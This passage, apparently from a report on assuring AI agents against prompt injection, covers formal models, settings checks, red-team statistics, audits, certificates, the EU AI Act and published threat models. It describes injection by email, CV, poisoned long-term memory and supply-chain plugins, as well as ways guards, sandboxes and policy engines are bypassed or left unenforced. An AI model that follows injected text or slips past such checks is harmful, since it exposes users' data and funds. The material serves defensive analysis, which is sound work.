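The authorisation models cover who may give the agent orders. A new person who wants to send it direct messages makes a pairing request, and the models check that these requests expire and that the number waiting stays below a cap. They also check that, in group chats where the agent answers only when mentioned, an unauthorised person can't use a control command to bypass that rule.

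Session isolation keeps direct messages from different people in separate conversations unless someone has linked them or configured the agent to combine them.

Tool gating covers running commands on a connected device, which the maintainers call the highest-risk capability. The command must be on an allowlist, and the owner must approve it at the time if the settings require approval. Each approval works only once.

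The misconfiguration models cover an owner who opens the agent's gateway to other machines. A remote attacker may be able to take over if the gateway doesn't require a password or token. The models show that requiring one keeps out an attacker who doesn't have it.

Later models add events that overlap in time, where model checking is especially useful. Suppose the cap on pairing requests is three, two are already waiting, and two more arrive together. The software checks each new request before recording either, so it counts two waiting both times and finds room. It then records both, which makes four. A test that sends one request at a time would not reveal the fault. TLC finds it because it tries every order in which the steps can happen. Programmers can prevent it by making the count and the recording a single step that nothing can interrupt.

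### Models that are supposed to fail

OpenClaw lists 18 model runs that should pass, which it calls green, and 17 that should fail, which it calls red. vignesh07's *clawdbot-formal-models*, the notes that accompanied the models under the project's earlier name, describes the red ones as deliberately buggy variants.

The red models guard against a check that passes without testing anything. If Maria's formal model omitted the sending step, s would stay at zero, the invariant would hold in every state, and TLC would report success.

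A red model for Maria might let the assistant send whenever she has approved at least one email, which changes the condition from s < a to a ≥ 1. TLC soon finds a counterexample in which Maria approves one email and the assistant sends it, then sends another, so s is 2 and a is 1. The failure shows that the invariant can detect an approval used twice. OpenClaw has a pair of models for this kind of bug.

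A red model shows that the check can catch the fault its author planted. It is weaker evidence about other faults, and it is useful only if the planted fault is the only difference between the two versions.

### The gap between the formal model and the program

OpenClaw's maintainers state that the suite does not prove that OpenClaw is secure in all respects, and that it does not verify the full TypeScript implementation. The results hold only within the states that TLC explored. Some claims also assume that the owner has installed and configured the software correctly.

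The maintainers also warn that the formal models and the code can stop matching. The models' author had started extracting tool names from the code and comparing them with the models, and planned an automatic job that would fail if they differed. As of October 2026, nothing connected the models to the automatic tests in OpenClaw's main repository. A programmer could therefore delete the approval check from the code, and all 35 runs would still give the expected results.

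Outsiders cannot repeat the runs either. In May 2026 OpenClaw gave instructions for downloading and running the models. By July the maintainers had added a warning to OpenClaw's *Formal verification* that the models' repository could not be found, and by October they had withdrawn the instructions. The suite may work exactly as the maintainers describe, but readers currently have to rely on that description.

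Other projects have tried to connect a formal model to the code. *AgentRFC* replays each counterexample against real software to see whether the flaw exists there too. This works well for failures but can't confirm a pass, because a pass produces no counterexample to replay.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) goes further with a small gate that releases or rejects an agent's requests. An initial attempt to run a model checker on the program itself stalled in standard library code before reaching the gate's own logic. The paper then compares the program with a formal model by sending both the same random sequences of operations and requiring the same decision and state after every operation. The verification work found two defects that testing had missed. In one, a request that the gate had already released could also be recorded as rejected. The comparison would also catch later drift between the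 program and the model, but the evidence that they match comes from a sample of random sequences.

### Checking the settings that a project ships

A simpler kind of check reads a program's actual settings, so it has no formal model that could drift from them. Apache Magpie is a collection of agent skills and tools that help open-source maintainers with work such as handling security reports. One of the tools, documented in *sandbox-lint*, examines the settings file that controls what Claude Code may do on a maintainer's computer.

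The tool compares the file with an approved copy and fails if they differ. It also applies fixed rules. For example, the sandbox must be on, the agent must not be able to read folders that hold passwords and keys, and the network allowlist must not admit every address. The tool applies these rules to the approved copy too, so a contributor cannot weaken both files together and still pass.

The check runs automatically whenever someone proposes a change to the settings, the approved copy or the tool's code. A legitimate change to a setting has to appear in both the settings file and the approved copy, so it is hard to loosen a setting by accident, and a reviewer can easily notice if someone does.

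The check cannot detect changes that maintainers make only on their own computers. Apache Magpie's threat model describes a maintainer who gives the agent access to a folder of credentials while troubleshooting a login problem, then forgets to undo it. The agent can read the credentials on its next run, but the check still passes because the file in the shared repository has not changed. Magpie's maintainers accept this gap and would reconsider it if a mechanism could confirm which settings are in force during a run.

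A correct settings file also doesn't prove that the sandbox works. Magpie has a separate tool that tests, from inside a running session, whether the sandbox is active. For harnesses with no settings file of their own, *sandbox-lint* confirms only that Magpie's protective components are present, not that the harness uses them. It also can't evaluate every rule that lets a command run without a prompt. The maintainers call that part of the check "a backstop, not a substitute" for human review.

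### What a clean run of trials establishes

Testing the language model's own behaviour requires statistics. Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts to hijack an agent, each with the same probability p of success, and all of them fail. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

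(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1 per cent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 299 as the minimum number of trials needed to exclude a 1 per cent rate. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean run on all of them still leaves a bound of 0.57 per cent.

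A rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but attackers can try repeatedly. The probability that at least one of m independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^m,

which is about 63 per cent when p is 1 per cent and m is 100. Putting the upper bound into this formula gives 1 − 0.05^(m/n). If an attacker makes as many attempts as the tester did, a clean test therefore leaves open a chance of success as high as 95 per cent.

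| Clean trials | Upper bound on the success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, because the table shows only which rates the trials did not rule out.

Clean runs are least informative about rare failures. Kaur compares harm rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. A clean run of 520 prompts is 77 per cent as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it hardly helps to tell them apart. The same test is quite useful at higher rates, since a clean run of 458 prompts is about a tenth as likely at a rate of 1 per cent as at 0.5 per cent.

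The strength of the evidence also depends on how good the attacks are. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds 90 per cent of the time against a vulnerable agent and 10 per cent of the time against a robust one. If the campaign fails once, the odds that the agent is vulnerable fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence that an agent's attack success rate is 0.05 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. But if a campaign succeeds 90 per cent of the time against both kinds of agent, a failure provides no evidence of robustness, because it is equally likely with either kind. A developer who reports a clean test should therefore describe the attacks as well as say how many were tried.

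One successful attack that testers can reproduce is enough to show that someone can hijack the agent. As Kaur notes, a test run in which no attack succeeds, however long, is almost no evidence that nobody can.

### Why an adaptive attacker beats the bound

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that later attacks will resemble those in the test. Both assumptions often fail.

Test attacks are often near-copies of one another, like the 63 almost identical ones in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. If a tester produces 300 trials by rewording ten attacks, they may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials, for which the upper bound is 26 per cent. Singh (2026) likewise cautions in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that counting separate episodes does not make them independent. Testers also have to subtract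 runs that crash or time out from the total, since these provide no observation.

An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so the probability of success can rise from one attempt to the next. If p₁ is the probability on the first attempt, p₂ the probability on the second given that the first failed, and so on, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ).

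Suppose an attacker succeeds 1 per cent of the time in the first 50 attempts, learns something about the defence, and then succeeds 5 per cent of the time in the next 50. The chance of at least one success is 95 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the success rate had stayed at 1 per cent for all 100 attempts.

The more serious problem is that the bound, like any result from a static test, applies only to the average attack on the tester's list. An agent can pass all 300 trials and still fail nine times in ten against one well-made email of a different kind. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also passed their original tests.

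In the challenge that Willison described, 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret. The formula would put the success rate below 0.05 per cent, but that estimate can be far off because it treats the emails as independent trials. The participants did not draw their emails at random from a fixed supply, and the next attacker won't either. Singh also proves that a clean assessment cannot by itself limit what an attacker with continued access does after it ends.

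Defenders sometimes benefit when attempts are not independent. If an attack always works in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the other 99, its average success rate is 1 per cent, but repeating it in the same scenario does not raise its chance of success. In Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate rose over 200 attempts, but more slowly than it would have if the attempts had been independent. The 63 per cent figure is therefore only a guide to how quickly small risks add up.

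### What probes do well

Probes are best at catching regressions. A programmer who tidies up some code may remove a protection without noticing. A probe of ordinary code can detect this within seconds and can run on every change, which a team of skilled attackers searching freely could not do.

Probes of a language model can also catch large regressions. Suppose an agent falls for 0.1 per cent of the attacks in a test, and its developer runs 100 independent trials after each update. If an update raises the rate to 5 per cent, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one attack will succeed. If it raises the rate only to 0.5 per cent, the chance is 39 per cent. Even with no change, about one run in ten will include a successful attack. The developer should therefore decide beforehand how many successful attacks will block a release, because it is tempting to rerun a failed test until it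 passes.

Writing a probe also forces developers to state exactly what they intend. A colleague can check or dispute "The assistant never sends more emails than Maria has approved", whereas "The assistant handles mail safely" is too vague to test. When a probe fails after a deliberate change, the developers have to decide whether the change or the invariant is wrong. Magpie's rule that every settings change must appear in two files has the same effect.

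### What a green result leaves untested

A probe can test only an invariant that somebody has written down. Maria's formal model counts approvals but does not check that the assistant sends the email she approved. An injection could replace that email with another, and s ≤ a would still hold. Similarly, OpenClaw's models check that a command is on the allowlist, but not that the owner wants it run.

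Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, measured how much three public safety tests for agents leave out. They turned each test's unsafe cases into short rules, such as an instruction to confirm something before acting, and checked that an agent with these rules passed every case. They then had a language model write new scenarios for the same tools. Even with all the rules, the agents acted unsafely in more than 20 per cent of the new scenarios, which shows that an agent can pass a whole test and still fail often on closely related tasks. The scenarios involved no attacker, only users with ordinary or ambiguous requests, so a gap in the tests need not involve prompt injection. The researchers designed the scenarios to cause trouble and had a language model judge the results, so the figure does not indicate how often agents misbehave in normal use.

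A security check also misses faults in components it doesn't test, such as the image loading that leaked data from Superhuman's mail assistant. Some faults appear only when two sound components work together. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) uses TLA+ to look for such faults between agent protocols. A single model of every combination would be too large to search, so each formal model covers one group of invariants and at most 12 operations, and would miss a fault that takes 13 operations to appear.

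A result may also fail to carry over to another configuration. In May 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers claimed that the agent kept direct messages from different people in separate sessions by default. By October they had reworded the claim. The default setting now puts all of a single owner's direct messages in one session, and owners whose agent serves several people should choose a stricter setting. The names of the model runs behind the claim did not change. Someone who saw only that those runs had passed might reasonably assume that a family sharing one agent had separate conversations, but that depends on a setting the family has to choose.

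New attacks are the hardest to guard against, even with ordinary code. Magpie has a tool called agent-guard that inspects certain commands before the agent runs them. It is ordinary code, so it does not follow injected instructions. But the project's records include six past issues caused by problems with how agent-guard handled the spelling or parsing of a command. Developers can write a probe for each known case to keep the same gap from reopening, but they cannot write one for a spelling nobody has thought of yet.

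## What can an adversarial audit or a certificate attest?

In an adversarial audit, skilled people or programs look for any way to break a system within a declared scope, so they can find weaknesses that nobody has thought to write a probe for. A certificate attests that a product or company met stated criteria when somebody examined it. Neither can attest that an agent like Maria's is immune to prompt injection.

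### What auditors add to a suite of probes

Auditors choose their own targets, whereas probes test only invariants that somebody has written down. Auditors can also combine features that look harmless separately. Suppose Maria's assistant may email only her contacts and may also save new contacts from incoming mail. Both features can pass their probes, yet together they could let a stranger become an approved recipient. An auditor who asks how addresses get onto the list will notice this gap, which a probe that only compares an address with the list will miss.

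Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which describes what the company's security toolkit for agents does not do, gives a similar example. If a policy lets an agent read a database and post messages to Slack, the agent can post the customer list in a public channel, because the toolkit evaluates each action separately.

Auditors may also discover that developers have been guarding against the wrong things. After a year of red-team exercises, Microsoft (2026) revised its list of the ways agents fail, adding seven entries. The first version had been largely a forecast, and the exercises confirmed some of its predictions, refuted others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. One new entry covers attacks through an agent's suppliers, in which a compromised plugin or prompt template carries instructions in ordinary language. Software that looks for tampered code misses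 these attacks because they don't change any program files.

### How Periculo found agents running without rules

Microsoft (2026) released its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April. The toolkit is an enforcement layer that checks each of an agent's actions against a policy the developer wrote.

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* credits an outside red-team analysis by Periculo with finding four configurations in which an agent can run without effective governance:

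- The developer has loaded no policy, and the toolkit allows every action by default.
- The developer has left the toolkit in permissive mode, which is meant for development and testing and also allows every action by default.
- A tool has an unexpected name, so a rule that refers to its usual name does not apply.
- The developer has imported the toolkit's code but never configured it.

The last case is especially misleading because the dashboard will still show an agent as "governed" if a developer adds the toolkit but forgets to load the policy files.

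Microsoft's main remedy is strict mode, in which the toolkit blocks anything the policy does not expressly allow. An agent with no policy can then do nothing, and a tool with an unfamiliar name stays blocked. The company also recommends rules that match name patterns instead of exact names, and it supplies two commands that check whether enforcement is in place. It is working on a warning for agents that start with no policy and a dashboard that shows what the toolkit is enforcing.

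An ordinary test of the policy would miss all this, because such a test begins by loading the policy. It then requests a forbidden action, such as deleting a file, and passes when the toolkit refuses. Adding a thousand more forbidden actions would not help. If F is the set of actions that the loaded policy forbids, the test checks that

the toolkit blocks a, for every action a in F.

With no policy loaded, F is empty and the statement is true, since there are no forbidden actions to block. Maria's formal model would have passed for the same reason if it had left out the sending step. Testing how the toolkit handles errors would also have been falsely reassuring, because the toolkit correctly denies an action if an error occurs while it is evaluating a policy. It allows everything only when it is working normally and has no rules to apply.

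A review of features can miss the problem as well. Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* compares the toolkit with NIST's guidance on managing AI risk. Under one requirement, it lists permissive mode among the features that let an organisation introduce policies gradually, and records no gaps. The description is fair because a permissive mode is useful while developers are still adjusting their rules, but Periculo's analysis dealt with what happens if they forget to turn it off.

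Once an audit has exposed a gap like this, developers can write a probe that starts an agent with no policy and fails if any action goes through. Microsoft also offers a template that runs a health check on the configuration before code leaves a developer's machine. Like Magpie's check of its settings file, this check cannot show that the version in use has the same settings.

### What a complete audit would have to cover

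The definition of immunity given earlier covered every text x that an attacker could place in front of one agent. An audit that was complete without qualification would also have to cover every configuration c, every combination of tools t and every model version m:

P(an outcome in B | x, c, t, m) = 0 for every x, c, t and m.

It would have to establish this against attackers with unlimited time, money and knowledge of the system.

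The configurations alone are too many to test. An agent with 20 optional tools and ten on/off settings has 2^30 configurations, which is more than a billion. Testing a single email on each would take 34 years at one test per second.

Auditors can avoid testing many combinations of tools when ordinary code makes the decision. If the mail tool checks every address whichever other tools are available, they can read the code for that check instead of testing each combination. When the outcome depends on the language model, they can only search for attacks that succeed.

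An audit can be complete only within a declared scope. That scope should name the agent, its model version, settings and tools, the access attackers had, how long they worked and which outcomes counted as a failure. Even within that scope, auditors can examine the permissions of all 20 tools, but they can't try every possible injection. If they report that no injection succeeded in 20 working days, they are describing how extensively they searched.

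A narrow scope can also leave out the weakness that matters most, such as the image loading in Superhuman's mail assistant.

### Threats that no benchmark tests

Auditors usually draw on published attacks and benchmarks, which have gaps of their own. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers into a grid. The rows are seven parts of an agent system, including the model, memory, tools and supply chain. The first three columns are for attacks that do harm at once, later in the same session or in a later session. The fourth is for harm with no fixed timing, such as a backdoor in the model's weights that waits for a trigger, or behaviour that gradually drifts.

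Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, and researchers had already documented attacks in three of those seven. One is the supply-chain attack that takes effect in a later session. The other two are dormant or gradual threats to an agent's use of tools and to coordination between agents.

Chu also examined ten benchmarks for agent security and found that none tests an attack that crosses from one session to another, lies dormant or builds up gradually. AgentDojo, for example, covers only single sessions. Suppose Maria's assistant reads an email in March that gives a false bank account for a supplier, and saves the account number in its long-term memory. In June it pays the supplier's invoice into that account. Each session looks ordinary on its own, so a test that covers only one would miss the attack. Chu recommends tests with at least five session changes between planting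 the text and checking for harm.

The figures for defences are rough. Chu alone assigned the papers to the grid, and does not claim that any cell's count is accurate to better than one paper. The survey also leaves out most work that companies have not published as research, so a cell may be empty even though some product already uses that kind of defence. The finding about benchmarks is firmer because readers can check ten named benchmarks themselves, but it describes the position in April 2026. Two months later, the Frontier Model Forum likewise wrote that many problems in agent security lack standard benchmarks or methods of adversarial testing.

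An auditor who relies on these benchmarks will inherit their gaps. The same is true of a certificate that rests on the auditor's work.

### How Common Criteria limits a certificate

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. It is unusually precise about what a certificate covers, although it was not designed for language models.

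The vendor first writes a document called a security target. It identifies the product, its version and the configuration to be evaluated, and states the threats and the assumptions about the product's surroundings, such as that administrators are trustworthy. A laboratory evaluates the product against that document, and a national body issues the certificate. If the vendor changes the product, the certificate does not automatically cover the new version.

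The evaluation also assumes an attacker of a certain strength. Evaluators add up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and product access an attack requires. The total places the attack on a scale, and the product has to withstand every attack within the assumed attacker's reach.

Common Criteria defines a residual vulnerability as a weakness that the assumed attacker cannot exploit in the product's intended environment, but a stronger one could. A certified product may therefore have weaknesses that its evaluators know about.

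Prompt injection would be a hard case under this scoring. An expert attacker adds 6 points and up to a week's work adds 1, while public information, unlimited access and an ordinary computer add none. If an expert needed a week to hijack Maria's assistant by email, the attack would score 7. The assistant would fail, because even the weakest of the four standard attackers is assumed to be capable of any attack scoring below 10. If the expert needed nearly three months, the time would add 10 points instead of 1, for a total of 16. The assistant could then pass against the two weakest attackers, with the injection as a residual vulnerability.

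That result might not last. Once somebody publishes the successful email, a person with no expertise can copy it in a few minutes, and the score falls to zero. The weakness can then no longer be called residual, even though the product hasn't changed. A model that writes attacks automatically would have a similar effect, because an attacker would need no expert and much less time.

### What current AI certificates cover

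The scheme aimed most directly at agents is AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess the vendor's controls, while AIUC itself runs the recurring technical tests, reviews the results and issues the certificate.

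The July 2026 requirements call for adversarial testing at least once a quarter, including prompt injection attempts and simulated malicious tool calls. Vendors must monitor for injection attempts and restrict their agents to authorised actions. Outside testers must check at least every three months whether the agent's tool calls can exceed its permissions. Human approval of sensitive tool calls is optional.

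AIUC illustrates the evidence with an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The vendor shows the agent's permitted tools, transaction limits and tool-call records. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The bank that uses the agent, not the tester, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says that auditors review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate. This is more demanding than a review of written policies, but the number of prompts means little without a description of the attacks. Logs can also be incomplete. Chu cites a study by Garcia and colleagues in which every agent framework lost at least 30 per cent of the evidence needed to trace the causes of an agent's actions.

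An AIUC-1 certificate is evidence that a vendor has controls against prompt injection and tests them regularly. The published requirement for adversarial testing sets no maximum attack success rate, so attacks could succeed much more often against one certified agent than another.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* describes a two-stage audit, with a document review followed by the main assessment, and surveillance visits after certification. A company could meet this standard and still sell an agent that is easy to hijack, provided it had assessed and managed the risk as the standard requires.

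Other schemes are adding requirements for AI. One from HITRUST, which runs a security certification programme, covers attacks that mislead a model or corrupt its training data. At least twice a year and after any AI security incident, a company must consider whether the models it produces need more protection. It must document its evaluation and carry out any measures it decides on. Meeting this requirement shows that the company has considered the problem, but not how well its models resist attack.

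| Scheme | What assessors examine | Who does the work | How often | What it can show about prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | A named product version in a stated configuration | A laboratory evaluates and a national body certifies | For each certified version, with a review of later changes | Resistance to an attacker of stated strength, if the security target includes the threat |
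| AIUC-1 | Controls and behaviour of an identified agent | Accredited auditors review controls; AIUC tests and certifies | Annual audit, technical tests at least quarterly | The vendor has controls against it and tests them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's system for managing AI | A certification body | Initial two-stage audit, then surveillance visits | The organisation has a process for managing such risks |

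### What the EU AI Act requires

These certificates are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life and to reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. The provider must judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall, and must test the system against measures and probabilistic thresholds that it has set beforehand. Because the article does not require zero risk, a provider can comply even if its system is not immune.

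Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against corrupted training data and against inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes.

Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had generally been due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products under EU safety legislation.

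Many agents will fall outside these rules because the Act has no high-risk category for agents as such. Maria's mail assistant would probably not count as high-risk. A system that scores job applicants would, and an applicant can attack it by hiding a line in a CV, as in the NCSC's example.

Chu argues that neither the Act nor its technical standards address attacks that arrive through a tool's output, persist in memory or arise between agents. Article 15 seems broad enough to cover at least the CV, since the applicant is an outsider trying to change the system's output. A more practical problem is that the article gives no test for how much resistance is enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also found legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Article 15 leaves it to the European Commission to encourage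 the development of benchmarks, and existing ones have the gaps that Chu describes.

Compliance will not always involve an outside auditor either. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment, the provider assesses conformity itself.

### Do certificates create false confidence?

The security specialist Lenny Zeltser raises three concerns about AIUC-1 in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The scheme does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors who compete for repeat business have a reason to be lenient. His most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies, which took payment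 from the companies they rated, and says this contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since they would bear losses on the agents they certify. This argument has some force, but only for losses the policies cover. A leak of private mail that leads to no insured claim would harm the customers more than it would harm AIUC.

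Marketing adds to the problem. BSI, which offers audits for the scheme, tells companies that certification helps show their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". AIUC is more careful when writing to regulators, stating that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety, and that a bank remains accountable for the agents it uses.

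AIUC also warns that reliance on a few assessors or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". Suppose ten banks use agents with the same weakness, and each tester has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. If each bank hires a different tester and their mistakes are independent, two banks on average remain exposed, and the chance that all ten remain exposed is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same test, the average is still two, but there is a 20 per cent chance that every bank remains exposed.

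The case for certificates is that a limited attestation can still help a buyer who would otherwise have only the vendor's word. How much it helps depends on how many weak products fail. Suppose half of all vendors have sound controls, and an audit passes 90 per cent of those vendors and 30 per cent of the others. The chance that a certified vendor has sound controls is then

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75 per cent,

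up from 50 per cent without the certificate. If lenient auditors pass 80 per cent of the weak vendors, the figure is only 53 per cent, and the certificate tells the buyer almost nothing. A scheme that published how many applicants fail would make its certificates much easier to interpret.

The case for certificates therefore holds if the scheme is strict and its scope is clear, but the critics are right that buyers cannot assume either. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Buyers also have to check their own installation. AIUC itself says that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular deployment is properly configured. Periculo's findings illustrate the difference, since even a flawless policy engine gives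 no protection if the customer forgets to load a policy.

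## How do published threat models record the gaps that remain?

While a certificate lists protections that somebody has checked, a published threat model can also list those a product lacks, which someone installing an agent may have to supply. The most useful entries say which mechanism falls short, when it fails, who bears the risk and what would make the maintainers reconsider. Apache Magpie publishes far more of this detail than OpenClaw or Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, though even its entries are often incomplete.

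### What Magpie claims

Magpie's skills are written instructions that an agent follows to do a software maintainer's work, such as importing an emailed vulnerability report or drafting a fix. They run on the maintainer's computer, inside a harness such as Claude Code. Magpie's threat model treats the maintainer as trusted and the people who write emails and bug reports as untrusted. It classes the language model as a "semi-trusted executor" because the model follows instructions but makes mistakes, and outside text can steer it.

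The November 2026 version claims 36 security properties. For each one, a table gives the conditions under which it holds, the symptom that would reveal a violation, a severity level and the source of the claim. For example, Magpie claims that a skill waits for the maintainer's explicit confirmation before changing anything. The condition is that the harness's confirmation prompts are on, the symptom is a change without a prompt, and the severity is "high", the second of four levels.

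Some claims look weaker when read with their conditions. Magpie claims that one type of installation stops if a version label no longer points to the version the project approved. According to the conditions, the agent makes this check for the framework itself by following written instructions, and no code enforces it. Magpie also claims that a project's own settings cannot weaken the basic safety rules. This is too strong, because according to another part of the document, the language model applies this rule when it reads the settings, and Magpie expressly does not guarantee that the model follows its instructions.

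Each claim also carries a tag that shows where it came from. There are four:

- "Documented" means that a file written by the maintainers states the claim.
- "Maintainer", with a date, means that a member of the project's management committee confirmed it on the record.
- "Assumption" marks a cautious default that nobody has approved.
- "Inferred" marks something that the drafter worked out from the code or from the absence of a feature.

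Of the 36 claims, 27 are tagged as documented and nine as confirmed by a maintainer. None is now tagged as inferred or assumed. When somebody reports a vulnerability, the maintainers are not allowed to dismiss the report because of an inferred or assumed claim. Magpie has skills that help draft threat models, so the tags also separate what a person decided from what an agent guessed. They do not show whether anyone has tested a claim.

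### Disclaimers and false friends

Magpie also has 17 disclaimed properties, which are protections the project expressly says it does not provide. For ten of them, a "false friend" column names a feature that people could mistake for the missing protection. The table gives some examples.

| Feature | What a user might assume | What the feature does |
|---|---|---|
| A skill's instruction never to do something | The agent cannot do it | Tells the model what to do, without enforcement |
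| agent-guard | It confines the agent | Checks a few kinds of command against a policy, and lets a command through if the check itself breaks |
| container-gateway | It isolates containers from the computer | Refuses dangerous container settings, but does not stop a container from breaking out |
| egress-gateway | It stops data from leaving | Filters by destination, so data can still leave through a permitted site such as GitHub |
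| Identifiers that replace personal details | They work like encryption | Act as pseudonyms, which anyone can confirm by testing a guess |

The column is valuable because most of these features have reassuring names and do something useful. One of the 36 claims, for example, is that agent-guard inspects every shell command. Without the disclaimer, a reader could easily conclude that agent-guard would stop the agent from reading a private key.

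Magpie's maintainers also use the disclaimers to handle vulnerability reports. They check the disclaimers before the claims, and close a report as "by design" if a disclaimer covers it. An overly broad disclaimer could therefore lead them to dismiss a real vulnerability, so several disclaimers have stated limits. For instance, the one for container-gateway does not cover the separation between different projects' containers, which Magpie claims to provide. The maintainers must escalate any report that fits no claim, disclaimer or other rule.

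One disclaimer directly concerns prompt injection. Magpie does not claim to defend against a targeted attacker who knows that the project's own files contain a secret. The recommended sandbox hides the folders where Magpie's tools keep their credentials, but an agent has to read the project's files to work on them. If a developer has left a password in one, the agent can read it and could send it out through sites on the network allowlist. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping secrets out of project files. Unlike Magpie's accepted gaps, this disclaimer has no stated conditions that would lead the maintainers to revisit it.

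### Three gaps that Magpie accepts

An accepted gap is a residual risk that the maintainers have written down and decided to tolerate for now. Magpie lists eleven for its security skills, each with an event that would lead the maintainers to reconsider it.

One gap recorded in Magpie's threat model is that nothing forces an agent to stay within the skill it is running. Each skill's instructions describe its job, and authors write them so that one skill does not start another. But a vulnerability report that an agent is importing could contain instructions to behave like the skill that writes fixes. Magpie's table of threats lists "skill-scope discipline" as a defence, but the fact that this is only a writing convention appears elsewhere in the document. The maintainers accept the gap because no mechanism exists to enforce the rule. They would reconsider if one appeared, or if anyone reported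 an agent drifting from one skill into another. An unnoticed attack would not be reported, so the gap could cause harm without prompting them to reconsider.

Another gap is the local sandbox override, in which a maintainer opens a credentials folder to fix a login problem and forgets to close it. In this case sandbox-lint gives false reassurance, because it checks only the settings that the project ships and so still passes. Magpie cannot stop people from editing files on their own computers, and under its threat model anyone who relaxes this protection accepts the resulting exposure. The entry is more useful than a warning alone because it includes an alternative, a diagnostic skill that can investigate the login problem without opening the folder.

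The last of the three gaps concerns the deny list, a list in the settings file of commands the harness is supposed to refuse. Magpie calls the list advisory because the agent can see it and it is not a real control. The maintainers keep it as an extra signal and as a hint to a well-behaved agent, but rely on the network allowlist instead. They would revisit the decision if harnesses began to enforce the list.

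A newer, more precise disclaimer about this gap covers only patterns that match shell commands, since the harness does enforce rules about which files its own reading and editing tools may touch. But according to the description of another Magpie tool, a shell command can change a file that the editing tool is not allowed to change. Someone who wanted to protect a file would need to read all three passages.

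Comparing entries can also reveal mistakes. Magpie's redactor replaces personal details in a report with identifiers before the model reads it. The threat table lists the redactor first among the defences against instructions hidden in a report, although replacing names would not remove an instruction. Another passage states that every skill runs the redactor whenever it reads untrusted text, but the list of accepted gaps shows that only some skills are connected to it. The column does not record that the redactor only appears to defend against hidden instructions.

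### The assumption that somebody reads

Some Magpie skills write code that a maintainer must review before the project accepts it. The threat model calls this reviewer the final defence and assumes that they are competent and acting in good faith. If text hidden in a bug report led the agent to propose undoing an earlier security fix, the reviewer would have to notice.

Magpie acknowledges that if the assumption fails and a maintainer approves everything, the maintainer has in effect created an agent that merges its own code, which the project has deliberately not built. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards body's Security Interest Group, recommends asking, for each assumption, what threat appears if it is false.

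A violated assumption is supposed to trigger a new audit, but the violation may go unnoticed because a careless approval looks the same in the records as a careful one. Most developers in Anthropic's study of permission requests failed to refuse a clearly dangerous command. Maintainers reviewing code for their own project are probably more careful, but the result is a reason to test whether they are careful enough. A project could occasionally plant a harmless but obvious fault in a proposed change and record how often reviewers catch it.

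### How OpenClaw rates prompt injection

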